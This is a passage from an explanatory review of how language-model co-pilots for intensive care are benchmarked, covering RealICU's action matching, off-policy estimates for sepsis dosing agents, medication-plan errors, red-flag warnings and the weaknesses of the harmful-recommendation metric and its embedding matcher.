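The two windows that Shen and colleagues present as case studies illustrate this. For the woman with the brain haemorrhage, the recommended actions are temperature management and monitoring her respiratory secretions, both taken nearly word for word from the team's entries. For the patient with the congenital heart condition, they are water by mouth and a daily weight, the only things recorded in the window's four entries. Weighing a patient and checking secretions also look like the routine monitoring that the physicians should have left out.

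### Sound advice that matches nothing

For the patient with the heart condition, ICU-Evo recommended holding or reducing the diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid), adjusting norepinephrine to the blood pressure, and checking the potassium. None of these matched, although a model could have scored full marks by recommending only that the patient drink water and be weighed. The physicians had just listed low blood pressure and reduced cardiac output as a problem, and noted that it was sensitive to how much blood was returning to the heart. Holding or reducing the diuretics is a sensible response to that.

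For the woman with the haemorrhage, ICU-Evo's advice to call the neurosurgeons urgently also went unmatched. Her brain tissue was at risk of being forced out of place, and many doctors would therefore agree with the advice unless the neurosurgeons were already involved.

A sound alternative that nobody recorded or added therefore scores the same as useless advice. This could affect many recommendations, since RealICU-Gold lists about 2.4 actions per window. If GPT-5.4 with structured memory always gave five recommendations and each matched at most one listed action, about three-quarters of its recommendations matched no listed action. Nobody has counted how many of those were reasonable.

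Good advice can also fail to match the recorded action because it comes earlier. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* describes ICUGuardian, an agent that rechecks each patient every hour and alerts doctors when a new treatment may be needed. In replayed records, it gave timely alerts for 78.7% of 61 new starts of vasopressors, ventilation, dialysis or blood products, with 271 alerts in total. Without the agent's maintained memory and workflow, the same underlying model, Qwen3.5, gave timely alerts for 41.0% of them, with 876 alerts in total.

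Three ICU physicians then reviewed 46 alerts, each paired with the time when treatment began. They didn't know which time was which and saw only the records available at each. They judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate, although the alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment. In RealICU, a recommendation to start a vasopressor that early would get no credit unless a physician had added it. However, the physicians were judging when to warn a doctor, which may be too early to start the drug.

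Physicians could remedy this by rating the models' own recommendations. Rating a random sample of 300 unmatched recommendations would estimate the share that are sound to within about six percentage points. ICUGuardian's reviewers similarly rated 207 answers to their own questions, finding 93.7% usable and 97.6% free of safety concerns. Those questions weren't all about treatment, so the figures don't measure the quality of recommended actions alone.

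A language model could do the rating more cheaply, but its ratings would need to be checked on this task. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating model raters against physicians separately for each criterion. A model that agrees with physicians about factual completeness may not agree with them about whether a treatment is appropriate or safe.

### What the models scored

The table gives the May 2026 results for recommended actions. It omits Gemini's Gold scores because Shen and colleagues report identical ones for Gemini and GPT-5.4 with structured memory, which looks like a copying error.

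| Model | Record given as | Gold Hit@5 | Gold Recall@5 | Scale Hit@5 | Scale Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full record | 25.9% | 15.2% | not run | not run |
| | Current window | 39.5% | 26.0% | 44.7% | 30.7% |
| | Retrieved windows | 49.6% | 31.3% | 46.6% | 33.1% |
| | Structured memory | omitted | omitted | 51.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record | 40.4% | 30.0% | not run | not run |
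| | Current window | 38.0% | 28.1% | 45.1% | 30.8% |
| | Retrieved windows | 48.0% | 39.8% | 50.9% | 43.5% |
| | Structured memory | 67.6% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Full record | 32.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% | 29.9% |
| | Current window | 35.2% | 24.2% | 44.0% | 29.5% |
| | Retrieved windows | 45.3% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 34.2% |
| | Structured memory | 52.6% | 35.7% | 51.5% | 32.7% |

Structured memory helps much less with recommended actions than with acute problems, where it beat retrieval by more than 20 points of Hit@5 on both sets. With GPT-5.4, its lead over retrieval for actions is 19.6 points on Gold but only 6.6 on Scale. On Scale, retrieval also equals or beats structured memory on Recall@5 for all three models.

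Dividing Recall@5 by Hit@5 gives the share of the list that a model covered in the windows where it matched anything. For GPT-5.4 on Scale, this share is 85% with retrieval and 64% with structured memory. Retrieval matched something less often, but it covered more of the list when it did. This may be because the team kept repeating the same few actions and the search program found an earlier window that contained them. A baseline that repeated the team's most recent actions would test this, but Shen and colleagues don't report one.

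Gemini's Hit@5 on Gold rose from 39.5% to 52.5% with a simpler form of memory, a running summary of the stay added to the current window. This was slightly above its score with retrieval.

The next table compares retrieval and structured memory by disease group.

| Disease group (Gold Hit@5) | Gemini, retrieval | Gemini, memory | GPT-5.4, retrieval | GPT-5.4, memory | Qwen, retrieval | Qwen, memory |
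|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 44.2% | 59.5% | 48.7% | 70.5% | 45.1% | 55.2% |
| Sepsis and severe infection | 53.5% | 51.4% | 43.0% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 53.0% |
| Injury and poisoning | 52.6% | 45.1% | 54.5% | 61.8% | 48.1% | 45.2% |
| Lungs | 50.5% | 55.1% | 31.9% | 76.7% | 46.3% | 67.5% |
| Gut and liver | 58.7% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 65.7% | 45.9% | 50.8% |

Shen and colleagues write that, with Gemini, retrieval matches or beats structured memory for sepsis and respiratory illness. Their table supports this for sepsis but not for respiratory illness, where memory leads by 4.6 points. Retrieval leads in only two groups, sepsis and injury and poisoning.

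They attribute this to treatment protocols in these illnesses, where recurring steps such as ventilator adjustments and stronger antibiotics make earlier windows a good guide to the next action. This is plausible, and it fits the suspicion that the score rewards repetition. But Gemini's difference in sepsis amounts to about three windows out of 150, and GPT-5.4 did far better with structured memory on the same patients. The pattern probably depends as much on the model as on the disease.

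### Estimating the effect of doses nobody gave

None of these scores measures whether patients would do better if doctors followed the advice. Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to estimate this from old records. A policy is a rule for choosing treatments, and the method uses data from patients treated under the doctors' policy to estimate how patients would have fared under the model's.

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to test SepsisAgent, a small language model trained to treat sepsis. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, from none to very high, which gives 25 possible treatments. Before deciding, it can test several of them on a simulator that predicts the patient's condition four hours later.

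The simplest form of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to stays in which the doctors happened to do what the model would have done:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{model}}(d_{it} \mid x_{it})}{P_{\text{doctors}}(d_{it} \mid x_{it})}$$

*G<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome score for stay *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that stay's weight. For each decision *t*, the numerator is the probability that the model would choose the recorded dose *d* for a patient in condition *x*, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would. Multiplying these ratios over a whole stay makes the weights very uneven. If the model is 1.5 times as likely as the doctors to choose each recorded dose in one stay, and two-thirds as likely in another, then after 12 decisions the first stay has a weight of 130 and the second 0.008. A few patients can therefore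 largely determine the estimate.

The doubly robust version, shown in the table, combines such weights with a separate model's predictions of each dose's outcome. Wu and colleagues also counted extreme doses, which they classed as underdosing (no vasopressor and little or no fluid when mean blood pressure is below 55 mmHg) or overdosing (a high dose of vasopressor when that pressure is above 95 mmHg). Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose models here.

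| Who chose the doses | Estimated value | Followed guideline rules | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 94.76% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.84 | 96.74% | 0.09% | 1.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 96.43% | 1.19% | 2.58% |
| o3 | 8.32 | 90.55% | 0.72% | 1.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.63 | 81.80% | 0.19% | 0.41% |
| o3 with simulator and guideline rules | 9.46 | 96.91% | 0.09% | 0.24% |
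| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 97.95% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than the clinicians on estimated value and guideline adherence, but it overdoses nearly 14 times as often and underdoses more than three times as often. The 725 test stays contain roughly 8,400 decisions, so Gemini's overdosing rate corresponds to about 217 overdoses, compared with 16 by the clinicians. DeepSeek, by contrast, has the worst guideline adherence in the table but gives few extreme doses.

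The weighting helps explain how a policy can have a higher estimated value and still recommend more unsafe doses. Suppose a model recommends a large dose of norepinephrine for a patient whose mean blood pressure is already 100. His doctors gave none, so the model had little chance of choosing the recorded treatment. His stay therefore gets almost no weight, and the model's mistake barely affects the average. The doubly robust estimate can include a predicted outcome for the overdose, but clinicians gave such doses in only 0.19% of decisions, so the prediction is based on very little data. Even a perfect estimate would be an average, in which better treatment for most patients could outweigh serious harm to a few.

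*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between two ways of learning treatment decisions from patient records. A model that imitates doctors stays close to the evidence but can't improve on their decisions, while one that maximises estimated value tends to choose "precisely the treatments the records cannot verify". As a compromise, the paper has a language model trained on doctors' decisions propose eight treatments. A separate program sets aside those on which its own estimates disagree, then picks the one with the highest estimated value from the rest. A separately trained language model writes the explanation only after the choice is made, so a persuasive argument can't influence the dose.

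On a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1, Pei and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Ignoring a small discount for later outcomes, that would mean cutting mortality from 15.2% to about 4.5%. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a similar reduction. Their score of 5.06 for the clinicians is almost exactly the average they would get at the cohort's 33% mortality if each survivor counted as +15 and each death as −15. On that scale, SepsisAgent's 10.01 would correspond to a mortality of about 17%. Better dosing of fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent half of all deaths from sepsis, let alone two-thirds, so most of these gains are probably errors in the estimates.

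Different estimators can also give conflicting results for the same policy. When Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash access to the simulator, the model's doubly robust value fell from 8.17 to 4.05, while the simpler weighted estimate rose from 9.09 to 10.01.

The counts of extreme doses are easier to trust because they don't depend on what would have happened to the patient. Wu and colleagues didn't train SepsisAgent on the rules that define extreme doses, so its low rates are a good sign. Its guideline score is less informative because the training penalised guideline violations.

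The simulator's predictions are also questionable. Wu and colleagues report a case in which SepsisAgent treats a 76-year-old man. The simulator predicts a platelet count of 59 after a low dose of fluid and 220 after a medium dose, a difference that the fluid could not plausibly cause in four hours. It later predicts a negative value for a liver enzyme, which is impossible. The agent chooses a very high dose of fluid because the simulated blood pressure and lactate look best. The man's record shows an oxygen saturation of 91% on 100% oxygen, a strong reason to be careful with fluid, but the agent's explanation for the dose doesn't mention his lungs.

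Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in general-purpose models that used the simulator. They tended to favor a quick recovery in blood pressure without accounting for the later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor. Human experts reviewed 241 stays and confirmed overdosing failures in 7.1% to 10.3% of them for the three general-purpose models and in 0.8% for SepsisAgent.

### Whole medication plans

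ICU treatment involves much more than two drugs on a grid. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) asked language models for complete drug plans. They wrote eight fictional ICU cases, used one as a worked example and tested four models on the other seven in autumn 2023. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every plan without knowing which model had written it.

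| Model | Reviews that found a life-threatening recommendation | Cases in which at least one pharmacist found one | Drugs the pharmacists would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 | 67.3% |
| Llama-2-70b | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 | 59.7% |
| Claude-2 | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 | 54.6% |

These models are now several generations old, so the rates don't describe current models. Each rate is also a share of reviews, not of cases, and the pharmacists often disagreed. The eight warnings about GPT-4's plans came from three cases with 21 reviews in total, so most reviewers of those plans saw nothing life-threatening.

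The kinds of mistake these models made are still worth testing for. One model recommended 250 ml of highly concentrated saline for raised pressure in the skull, where the usual dose is 30 ml. GPT-3.5 recognised sepsis and recommended the guideline dose of 30 ml of fluid per kilogram, which was wrong for this patient because he had already received it. The models also tended to copy drugs from the current medication list, including one with no clear reason to continue.

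The pharmacists' continuation rate covers only the drugs that a model listed, so a plan that omits a needed antibiotic could still score 100%. RealICU's Recall@5, by contrast, penalises missing actions but not unnecessary ones. A fair test of a treatment plan needs to account for both missing and unnecessary actions.

Chase and colleagues also found that the models struggled to adjust doses for failing kidneys, and newer work suggests the problem persists. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available language models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The answers varied widely, often conflicted with the researchers' consensus review of the literature, and sometimes included invented citations. Dosing is hard in these patients because the dialysis machine removes some of the drug. Even the right antibiotic can fail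 if the dose is too low or poison the patient if it is too high. Shen and colleagues don't report testing RealICU's matcher on pairs of phrases that name the same drug at different doses.

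## Red-flag actions: harmful for this patient at this time

RealICU's fourth output is a list of red-flag actions, treatments that could harm this patient if someone gave them now. In the body of their paper, Shen and colleagues define these loosely, as high-risk actions that may be harmful given the patient's current physiology or course. Their prompt for Oracle is stricter. It puts an action on the list only if four conditions hold:

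- A reasonable clinician might consider the action.
- It would harm this particular patient.
- Evidence about this patient supports the warning.
- The team should strictly avoid it from this point on.

A red-flag action must be one that someone might be tempted to take. Otherwise, the list could include giving the invented man with septic shock a litre of potassium chloride, which would kill him but which no doctor needs to be warned against. Such entries would also make every model look safe, because no model would recommend them.

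The action must harm this patient, because otherwise the list would include every general risk, as a drug leaflet does. Norepinephrine can severely reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes, but the man would die without it. Harm therefore has to mean that the likely damage outweighs the likely benefit, although the prompt doesn't spell this out.

If a warning came without evidence from the record, a doctor couldn't check it, and a reviewer could red-flag ceftriaxone at hour 14 because of the laboratory report from hour 30.

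The word "strictly" excludes second-best choices, such as raising the man's norepinephrine again instead of adding vasopressin. The warning about fluid also needs a time, because otherwise it would apply to his first hour, when a litre may well have been right. The prompt asks for actions to avoid "going forward", which sets when the warning starts but not when it ends.

### What falls outside the definition

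| Category | Example for the invented man | Why it isn't a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| General contraindication | Penicillin for people with a penicillin allergy | He has no such allergy |
| Drug-interaction alert | Fentanyl and midazolam together can suppress breathing | A ventilator is breathing for him, and doctors often combine these drugs to sedate ventilated patients |
| Useless action | Another chest X-ray an hour after the last one | It wastes time but does little harm |
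| Omission | Nobody gives the next dose of antibiotic | The harm comes from something the team didn't do |
| Recorded action rated potentially harmful | A litre of fluid that he received half an hour ago | It has already happened, so only the next litre can be a red flag |

A general contraindication becomes a red flag when it applies to the patient and someone might overlook it. For example, metformin, a common diabetes drug, is dangerous when the kidneys are failing, and a doctor could easily restart it from the man's list of home medicines.

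RealICU's physicians labelled red flags separately from their ratings of recorded actions. They rated about 114 recorded actions potentially harmful, but the final set has 1,058 red flags. Even if each of those actions had its own flag, nearly nine in ten flags would concern other actions.

ICU staff tend to dismiss warnings that don't account for the patient's situation, as they do with drug-interaction alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that staff override about 90% of these alerts, and that 84% of the overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. If both figures describe the same alerts, staff seem to be right to override about 76% of all alerts and wrong to override about 14%. The review also reports a trial in nine Dutch ICUs, with 9,887 patients, in which doctors saw only the alerts for high-risk combinations. This reduced the use of such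 combinations by 12–14%.

### Hyperosmolar therapy after a brain haemorrhage

The woman with the brain haemorrhage discussed earlier is 55 and on her eighth day in intensive care. Her haemorrhage was subarachnoid, meaning she bled into the space around the brain. The skull can't expand, so a swelling brain raises the pressure inside it. This can cut off the brain's blood supply or force brain tissue out of place (herniation). The pressure in her skull had earlier exceeded 40 mmHg, and the team treated it with mannitol, sedation and a drain. Shortly before the window in question, it was 21 mmHg.

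Raised pressure normally calls for hyperosmolar therapy, a dose of either mannitol (a sugar alcohol) or concentrated saline. It works in four steps:

1. The dose raises the osmolality of the blood, which is its concentration of dissolved particles.
2. Water moves from the brain into the more concentrated blood.
3. The brain shrinks slightly and the pressure falls.
4. The effect fades over some hours as the normal balance between brain and blood returns.

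*Fluid Management in Patients with Concomitant Acute Brain Injury and ARDS* cites a meta-analysis in which concentrated saline lowered the pressure by an average of 8.9 mmHg in 175 patients with this kind of haemorrhage.

ICU-Evo recommended doses of mannitol or 3% saline if intracranial pressure stayed above 20–22 mmHg. But the woman's sodium was already 155 mEq/L (normal is about 135 to 145) and her osmolality was 325 mOsm/kg (normal is about 275 to 295). The physicians red-flagged further routine doses and reserved an emergency dose as a last resort for acute herniation.

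Both drugs would make her blood even more concentrated. Saline adds sodium, while mannitol passes into the urine and takes water with it. *Potentially Detrimental Effects of Hyperosmolality in Patients Treated for Traumatic Brain Injury* warns that high osmolality can impair the kidneys, heart and immune system. It can also make the barrier between blood and brain leakier, which undermines the treatment. Kidney injury is a particular worry because *Low-chloride- versus high-chloride-containing hypertonic solution for the treatment of subarachnoid hemorrhage–related complications* associates it with a more than fourfold increase in hospital deaths after a haemorrhage like hers, though sicker patients are also more likely to develop it.

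Later doses probably also help less. Over several days, brain cells adapt to concentrated blood by building up their own dissolved particles, so each new dose draws out less water.

The limits are less certain than the physicians' phrase "contraindicated and dangerous" implies. Cook, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for the Acute Treatment of Cerebral Edema in Neurocritical Care Patients*, write that an upper sodium range of 155–160 mEq/L "may be reasonable", but they rate the evidence as very low quality. They also cite recent work in which the rate of kidney injury was no different when osmolarity exceeded 320, a traditional cut-off for mannitol. *Acute kidney injury in neurocritical care* cites the same guideline but misquotes the sodium range as 150–155. The woman's sodium was 155, which is the top of the misquoted range but the bottom of the correct one, so two well-read doctors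 could disagree about whether she had reached the limit.

For patients with this kind of haemorrhage, Cook and colleagues suggest giving single doses of concentrated saline in response to symptoms, rather than aiming for a particular sodium level. ICU-Evo's advice roughly matches this, but it called for a dose whenever intracranial pressure stayed above 20–22 mmHg. The physicians allowed a dose only as a last resort for acute herniation because of the patient's sodium and osmolality.

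Shen and colleagues trace the mistake to ICU-Evo's memory. A stored note predicted sudden pressure crises and recommended "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment, but the trend memory contained no sodium values to weigh against that advice. ICU-Evo did recommend frequent blood tests, but its examples were potassium and glucose, not sodium.

### Conditions, doses and expiry times

"Avoid hyperosmolar therapy" would be a dangerous warning for this woman. If one of her pupils suddenly widened, a sign of herniation, she could die within the hour, and a dose would be worth the risk to her kidneys. A usable flag therefore needs more than a treatment's name. In the table, the first three entries for the two RealICU patients follow the physicians' labels. The last row and the column for the invented man are illustrations.

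| | Woman with the haemorrhage | Patient with the heart condition | Invented man with septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Mannitol or concentrated saline | Extra oxygen | Intravenous fluid |
| What makes it dangerous | Routine further doses | Aiming for a saturation above 95% | Another full litre |
| Exception | Emergency dose for acute herniation | Saturation below 85%, or symptoms | Sudden heavy bleeding |
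| When to reconsider | At the next sodium and osmolality results | Probably not during this stay, because the condition is chronic | When his lungs clear |

The dose matters because routine mannitol can add up to much more than a single emergency dose. *Diagnosis and management of elevated intracranial pressure in the emergency department* gives a standard dose of 0.5 to 1 gram per kilogram, which doctors can repeat every four to six hours. A 70 kg patient could therefore receive 35 to 70 grams up to six times a day.

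A flag's expiry time depends on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. Cook and colleagues advise checking blood values between twice a day and every two hours during treatment with concentrated saline, so a flag based on yesterday's sodium shouldn't still be displayed today. RealICU stores each flag as free text with supporting evidence. The physicians could write an exception into the text, as they did here, but the format has no separate field for a condition, dose or expiry time.

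Language models are also worse at withdrawing a warning than at giving one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on questions in which one change to the patient switches a safety rule on or off. One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. The rule doesn't apply to a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52, but one model still recommended reducing his dose.

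On average, the models were right 57.7% of the time when a warning applied and 37.1% when it no longer did. They usually hadn't overlooked the change, since they mentioned it in 85.6% of their wrong answers when the warning no longer applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also one of RealICU's models, was one of three exceptions to the pattern, at 74.6% and 77.9%, but it answered both questions in a matched pair correctly only 48.3% of the time. These were short multiple-choice cases, and a model has many more chances to miss the change in an ICU record.

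### Naming a danger and avoiding it

For red-flag actions, RealICU measures only whether a model avoids recommending them. Its harmful recommendation rate (HRR) is based on the share of a model's recommendations that match the reference red flags. The project's website describes the task as identifying actions to avoid. The paper includes a prompt, worded almost the same as Oracle's, that asks the tested model to write its own red-flag list, but Shen and colleagues report no score for any tested model's list.

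A model can be good at avoiding red-flag actions in its own recommendations but bad at warning about them, or the reverse. A model that recommended only a daily weight for every patient would avoid nearly all red flags, but it couldn't warn a doctor who was about to order mannitol. A model can also recognise a danger and then respond to it badly.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, review the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action, but it identified every problem and proposed a fully correct response for only 71 of those patients (34%).

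In one case, the model flagged a dangerous combination of methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory painkiller but recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have caused a serious illness to flare up. It should have suggested asking a specialist. In another case, it recommended stopping an antidepressant at once instead of tapering it. The reviewing clinician saw the model's answers while judging them, which probably made the results look better than they were.

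Models may also be worse at naming dangers than treatments because of gaps in what they learn about drugs. *LABEL* (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. Accuracy rose with model size by 18.3 percentage points on what a drug treats, but by only 5.0 points on when it is dangerous. When given a passage that stated the fact, the models used contraindications just as well as treatment facts, so giving a co-pilot a drug reference could help. These models are small and old, though, and the gap may be narrower in current ones.

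A model with only a drug reference can't find the patient's sodium level. *RxSafeBench* (2025) reports that models have particular trouble with medication risks that are implied but not stated in a consultation. Many ICU dangers are implied in the same way. For example, the record may show a sodium of 155 but no warning to avoid mannitol.

### Scoring a warning function

A test of warnings has to include cases that don't need one. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 invented prescription cases, of which 46.8% are safe. About half of the safe cases are near-misses that look risky but aren't. For each case, a model receives the patient's profile, classifies the prescription as safe or unsafe, and identifies any risks from 17 categories. The table compares three of the results.

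| Model | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, a general safety filter, untrained on the task | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained on the task | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to check the patient's details one risk at a time | 96.0% | 7.2% |

Llama Guard 2 caught more of the dangerous prescriptions than the trained Qwen model, but it also flagged four out of five safe ones. The Qwen model is much better overall, though it got the full set of risk categories right in only 71.2% of cases.

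A false-alarm rate of 7.2% would also be a bigger problem in a hospital than in this benchmark, where more than half the prescriptions are unsafe. In RealICU, physicians rated about 5% of recorded actions potentially harmful. If the trained model performed equally well on 1,000 of these recorded actions, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 68, so most of its warnings would be false. ICU cases are harder than these outpatient prescriptions, so the actual share of false warnings would probably be higher.

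For an ICU co-pilot, a fuller test would report at least five things:

- the share of reference red flags that the model names;
- the number of false warnings per patient-day, after physicians have checked the warnings that match nothing on the list;
- performance on near-misses, such as a patient with the same brain pressure but a sodium of 142;
- whether the exceptions and doses are right;
- how soon a warning appears when the evidence changes, and how soon it goes away.

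Over-warning can directly harm a patient if a doctor holds back a treatment the patient needs. It also leads staff to ignore the screen. RealICU-Gold has an average of 1.14 red flags per window, so even a perfect tool that repeated its whole list every half hour would show about 650 warnings a day in a 12-bed unit, most of them repeats. It would make more sense to show a warning only when it is new or when someone starts to order the treatment.

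### What the physicians' disagreement implies

The physicians proposed 1,220 red flags for RealICU-Gold, and 1,058 (86.7%) passed the agreement check, the lowest share of the four tasks. The median is one flag per window, and most windows have one or none.

Red flags kept a smaller share of their labels than recommended actions did, even though the published agreement between physicians was higher for red flags. The labelling method may explain this. If one physician rates a recorded action best practice and another rates it acceptable, they disagree, but both ratings would put the action on the recommended list, whereas only one rating would make it a red flag.

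A missing red flag is also ambiguous. Physicians rated recorded actions one by one, but they had to come up with the red flags themselves. If only one physician warned against mannitol, the other may have considered it safe or may not have thought of it. The two might also have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a reasonable doctor would consider the treatment, or whether a sodium of 155 was high enough to justify the warning.

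The 162 dropped flags could therefore include real dangers that one physician caught and another missed. Shen and colleagues could find out how often this happened by showing each dropped flag to the physician who hadn't raised it and asking whether the action would be dangerous. At a minute per flag, that would take less than three hours. Flags the physician accepted could go back on the list. Those still in dispute could form a separate set, so that a model's harmful recommendations could be counted with and without them.

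## Building a safety check: lists, matching, denominators and severity

To turn a list of red flags into a safety score, someone has to decide when a recommendation counts as being on the list, what to divide the count by, and whether a fatal mistake weighs more than a minor one. Shen and colleagues settled all of this in one formula, the harmful recommendation rate (HRR):

$$\text{HRR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{\sum_{t}|\hat{A}_t \cap R_t|}{\sum_{t}|\hat{A}_t|}$$

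*S* is the set of patient stays, *Â<sub>t</sub>* is the model's list of up to five recommendations at window *t*, and *R<sub>t</sub>* is the reference list of red-flag actions for that window. For each stay, the formula divides the number of recommendations that match a red flag by the total number of recommendations. HRR is the average of these shares over all stays.

### What to divide by

Suppose 5 of a model's 50 recommendations during one patient's stay match a red flag, as do 4 of its 10 recommendations during another patient's stay. HRR is the average of the two shares, 10% and 40%, which is 25%. Pooling the recommendations instead gives 9 out of 60, or 15%.

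Both figures are valid. The 25% gives each patient equal weight, while the 15% is the chance that a recommendation picked at random from the screen is harmful. The choice makes little difference on RealICU-Gold, because each stay contributes about ten windows. It could matter a lot on RealICU-Scale, where equal weighting counts a two-day stay as much as a two-month one.

A bigger problem is that both versions divide by the number of recommendations, which the model controls. The table shows three invented answers for the woman with the brain haemorrhage, for whom the physicians red-flagged routine hyperosmolar therapy.

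| Advice for this window | Harmful recommendations | Share of recommendations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mannitol | 1 | 100% |
| Routine mannitol; check glucose; check temperature; turn the patient; clean her mouth | 1 | 20% |
| Nothing at all | 0 | Adds nothing to either sum |

The second answer is as dangerous as the first, but its four harmless filler recommendations cut its HRR by 80%. A model that recommended one blood test on the first day and nothing after that would score better still, with a perfect HRR of zero, even if the patient died from lack of treatment. Counting harmful recommendations per patient-day would remove the reward for filler, but the metric would still reward silence unless omissions were counted separately.

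HRR also misses any harm that isn't on the list. Suppose the list for the invented man with septic shock has two entries, another litre of fluid and gentamicin, and a model recommends restarting his metformin. HRR counts this advice as safe, even though his kidneys are failing. Most RealICU windows have one red flag or none, so HRR could miss many kinds of dangerous advice that no physician anticipated.

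### How the matcher decides

The reference lists and the models' answers are both free text, so a program has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. RealICU's matcher uses a version of PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles, to convert each phrase into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, arranged so that phrases used in similar contexts get similar lists. The matcher then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

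$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

If each phrase were represented by two numbers instead of hundreds, phrases at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while phrases at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have a similarity of 0. RealICU counts two phrases as a match if their similarity is 0.5 or more.

Shen and colleagues chose that threshold with the help of an intensive care specialist, who labelled 100 pairs of action phrases, half of which matched. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

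| Threshold | True matches found, out of 50 | False matches, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 0 |

At 0.5, the precision is 1.00 and the recall 0.92. These figures probably overstate performance slightly, because Shen and colleagues picked the threshold that did best on these 100 pairs and then reported its performance on the same pairs. False matches fall from 14 to 5 to 0 as the threshold rises, so one or two at 0.5 in a new sample wouldn't be surprising.

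Even taken at face value, zero errors in 50 pairs is weak evidence, because a matcher with a true false-match rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors. The matcher compares each recommendation with every red flag for that window, and Gold has an average of 1.14 red flags per window, so up to about 6.6% of harmless recommendations could be counted as harmful.

That is large compared with the rates the benchmark measures. On RealICU-Scale, which also has a median of one red flag per window, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had HRRs between 6.6% and 9.6%. Missed matches lower the measured rate. If 10% of a model's recommendations were truly on the red-flag list and the matcher had a recall of 0.92, the measured rate could be anywhere from 9% to 15%, depending on the matcher's false-match rate.

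The 6% limit applies only to pairs like those in the calibration set, and Shen and colleagues don't describe how they chose the pairs that didn't match. Random pairs, such as a potassium test and a chest drain, are easy to tell apart. A recommendation and a red flag for the same patient at the same hour are often about the same drug, so the matcher's error rate on such pairs could be much higher.

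### Opposite advice in similar words

For the woman with the haemorrhage, "avoid further mannitol" would be excellent advice, but it shares most of its words with the red flag. If the matcher mainly detects the topic, it will count this correct warning as a harmful recommendation, and a model that warns about dangers will look worse than one that never mentions them.

Research on other embedding models suggests that this is a real risk. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about polar bear research and obesity with a rewording and with its own negation. For most of the general-purpose models, the rewording is not much closer than the negation, as it should be. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns of the same problem in medical text, where "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" can score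 as highly similar. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), which looked at embeddings as a way to grade answers, the negation of the correct answer scored close to the correct answer.

The failure can be almost total when a task depends on telling agreement from contradiction. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a search for biomedical papers that contradict a given claim. An elaborate embedding-based method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, where 1 means the first result is always right. A system built on keyword search did far better.

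Embedding models are also weak on doses and targets. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 of them could find the text with the right numerical detail. Their average accuracy was 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), many models place numbers by how they are written, so two numbers that share digits can end up closer together than two of similar size. Numerical closeness mattered more than spelling in only five of the models. A matcher with this weakness might treat 0.3 and 0.03 micrograms of norepinephrine as nearly the same dose.

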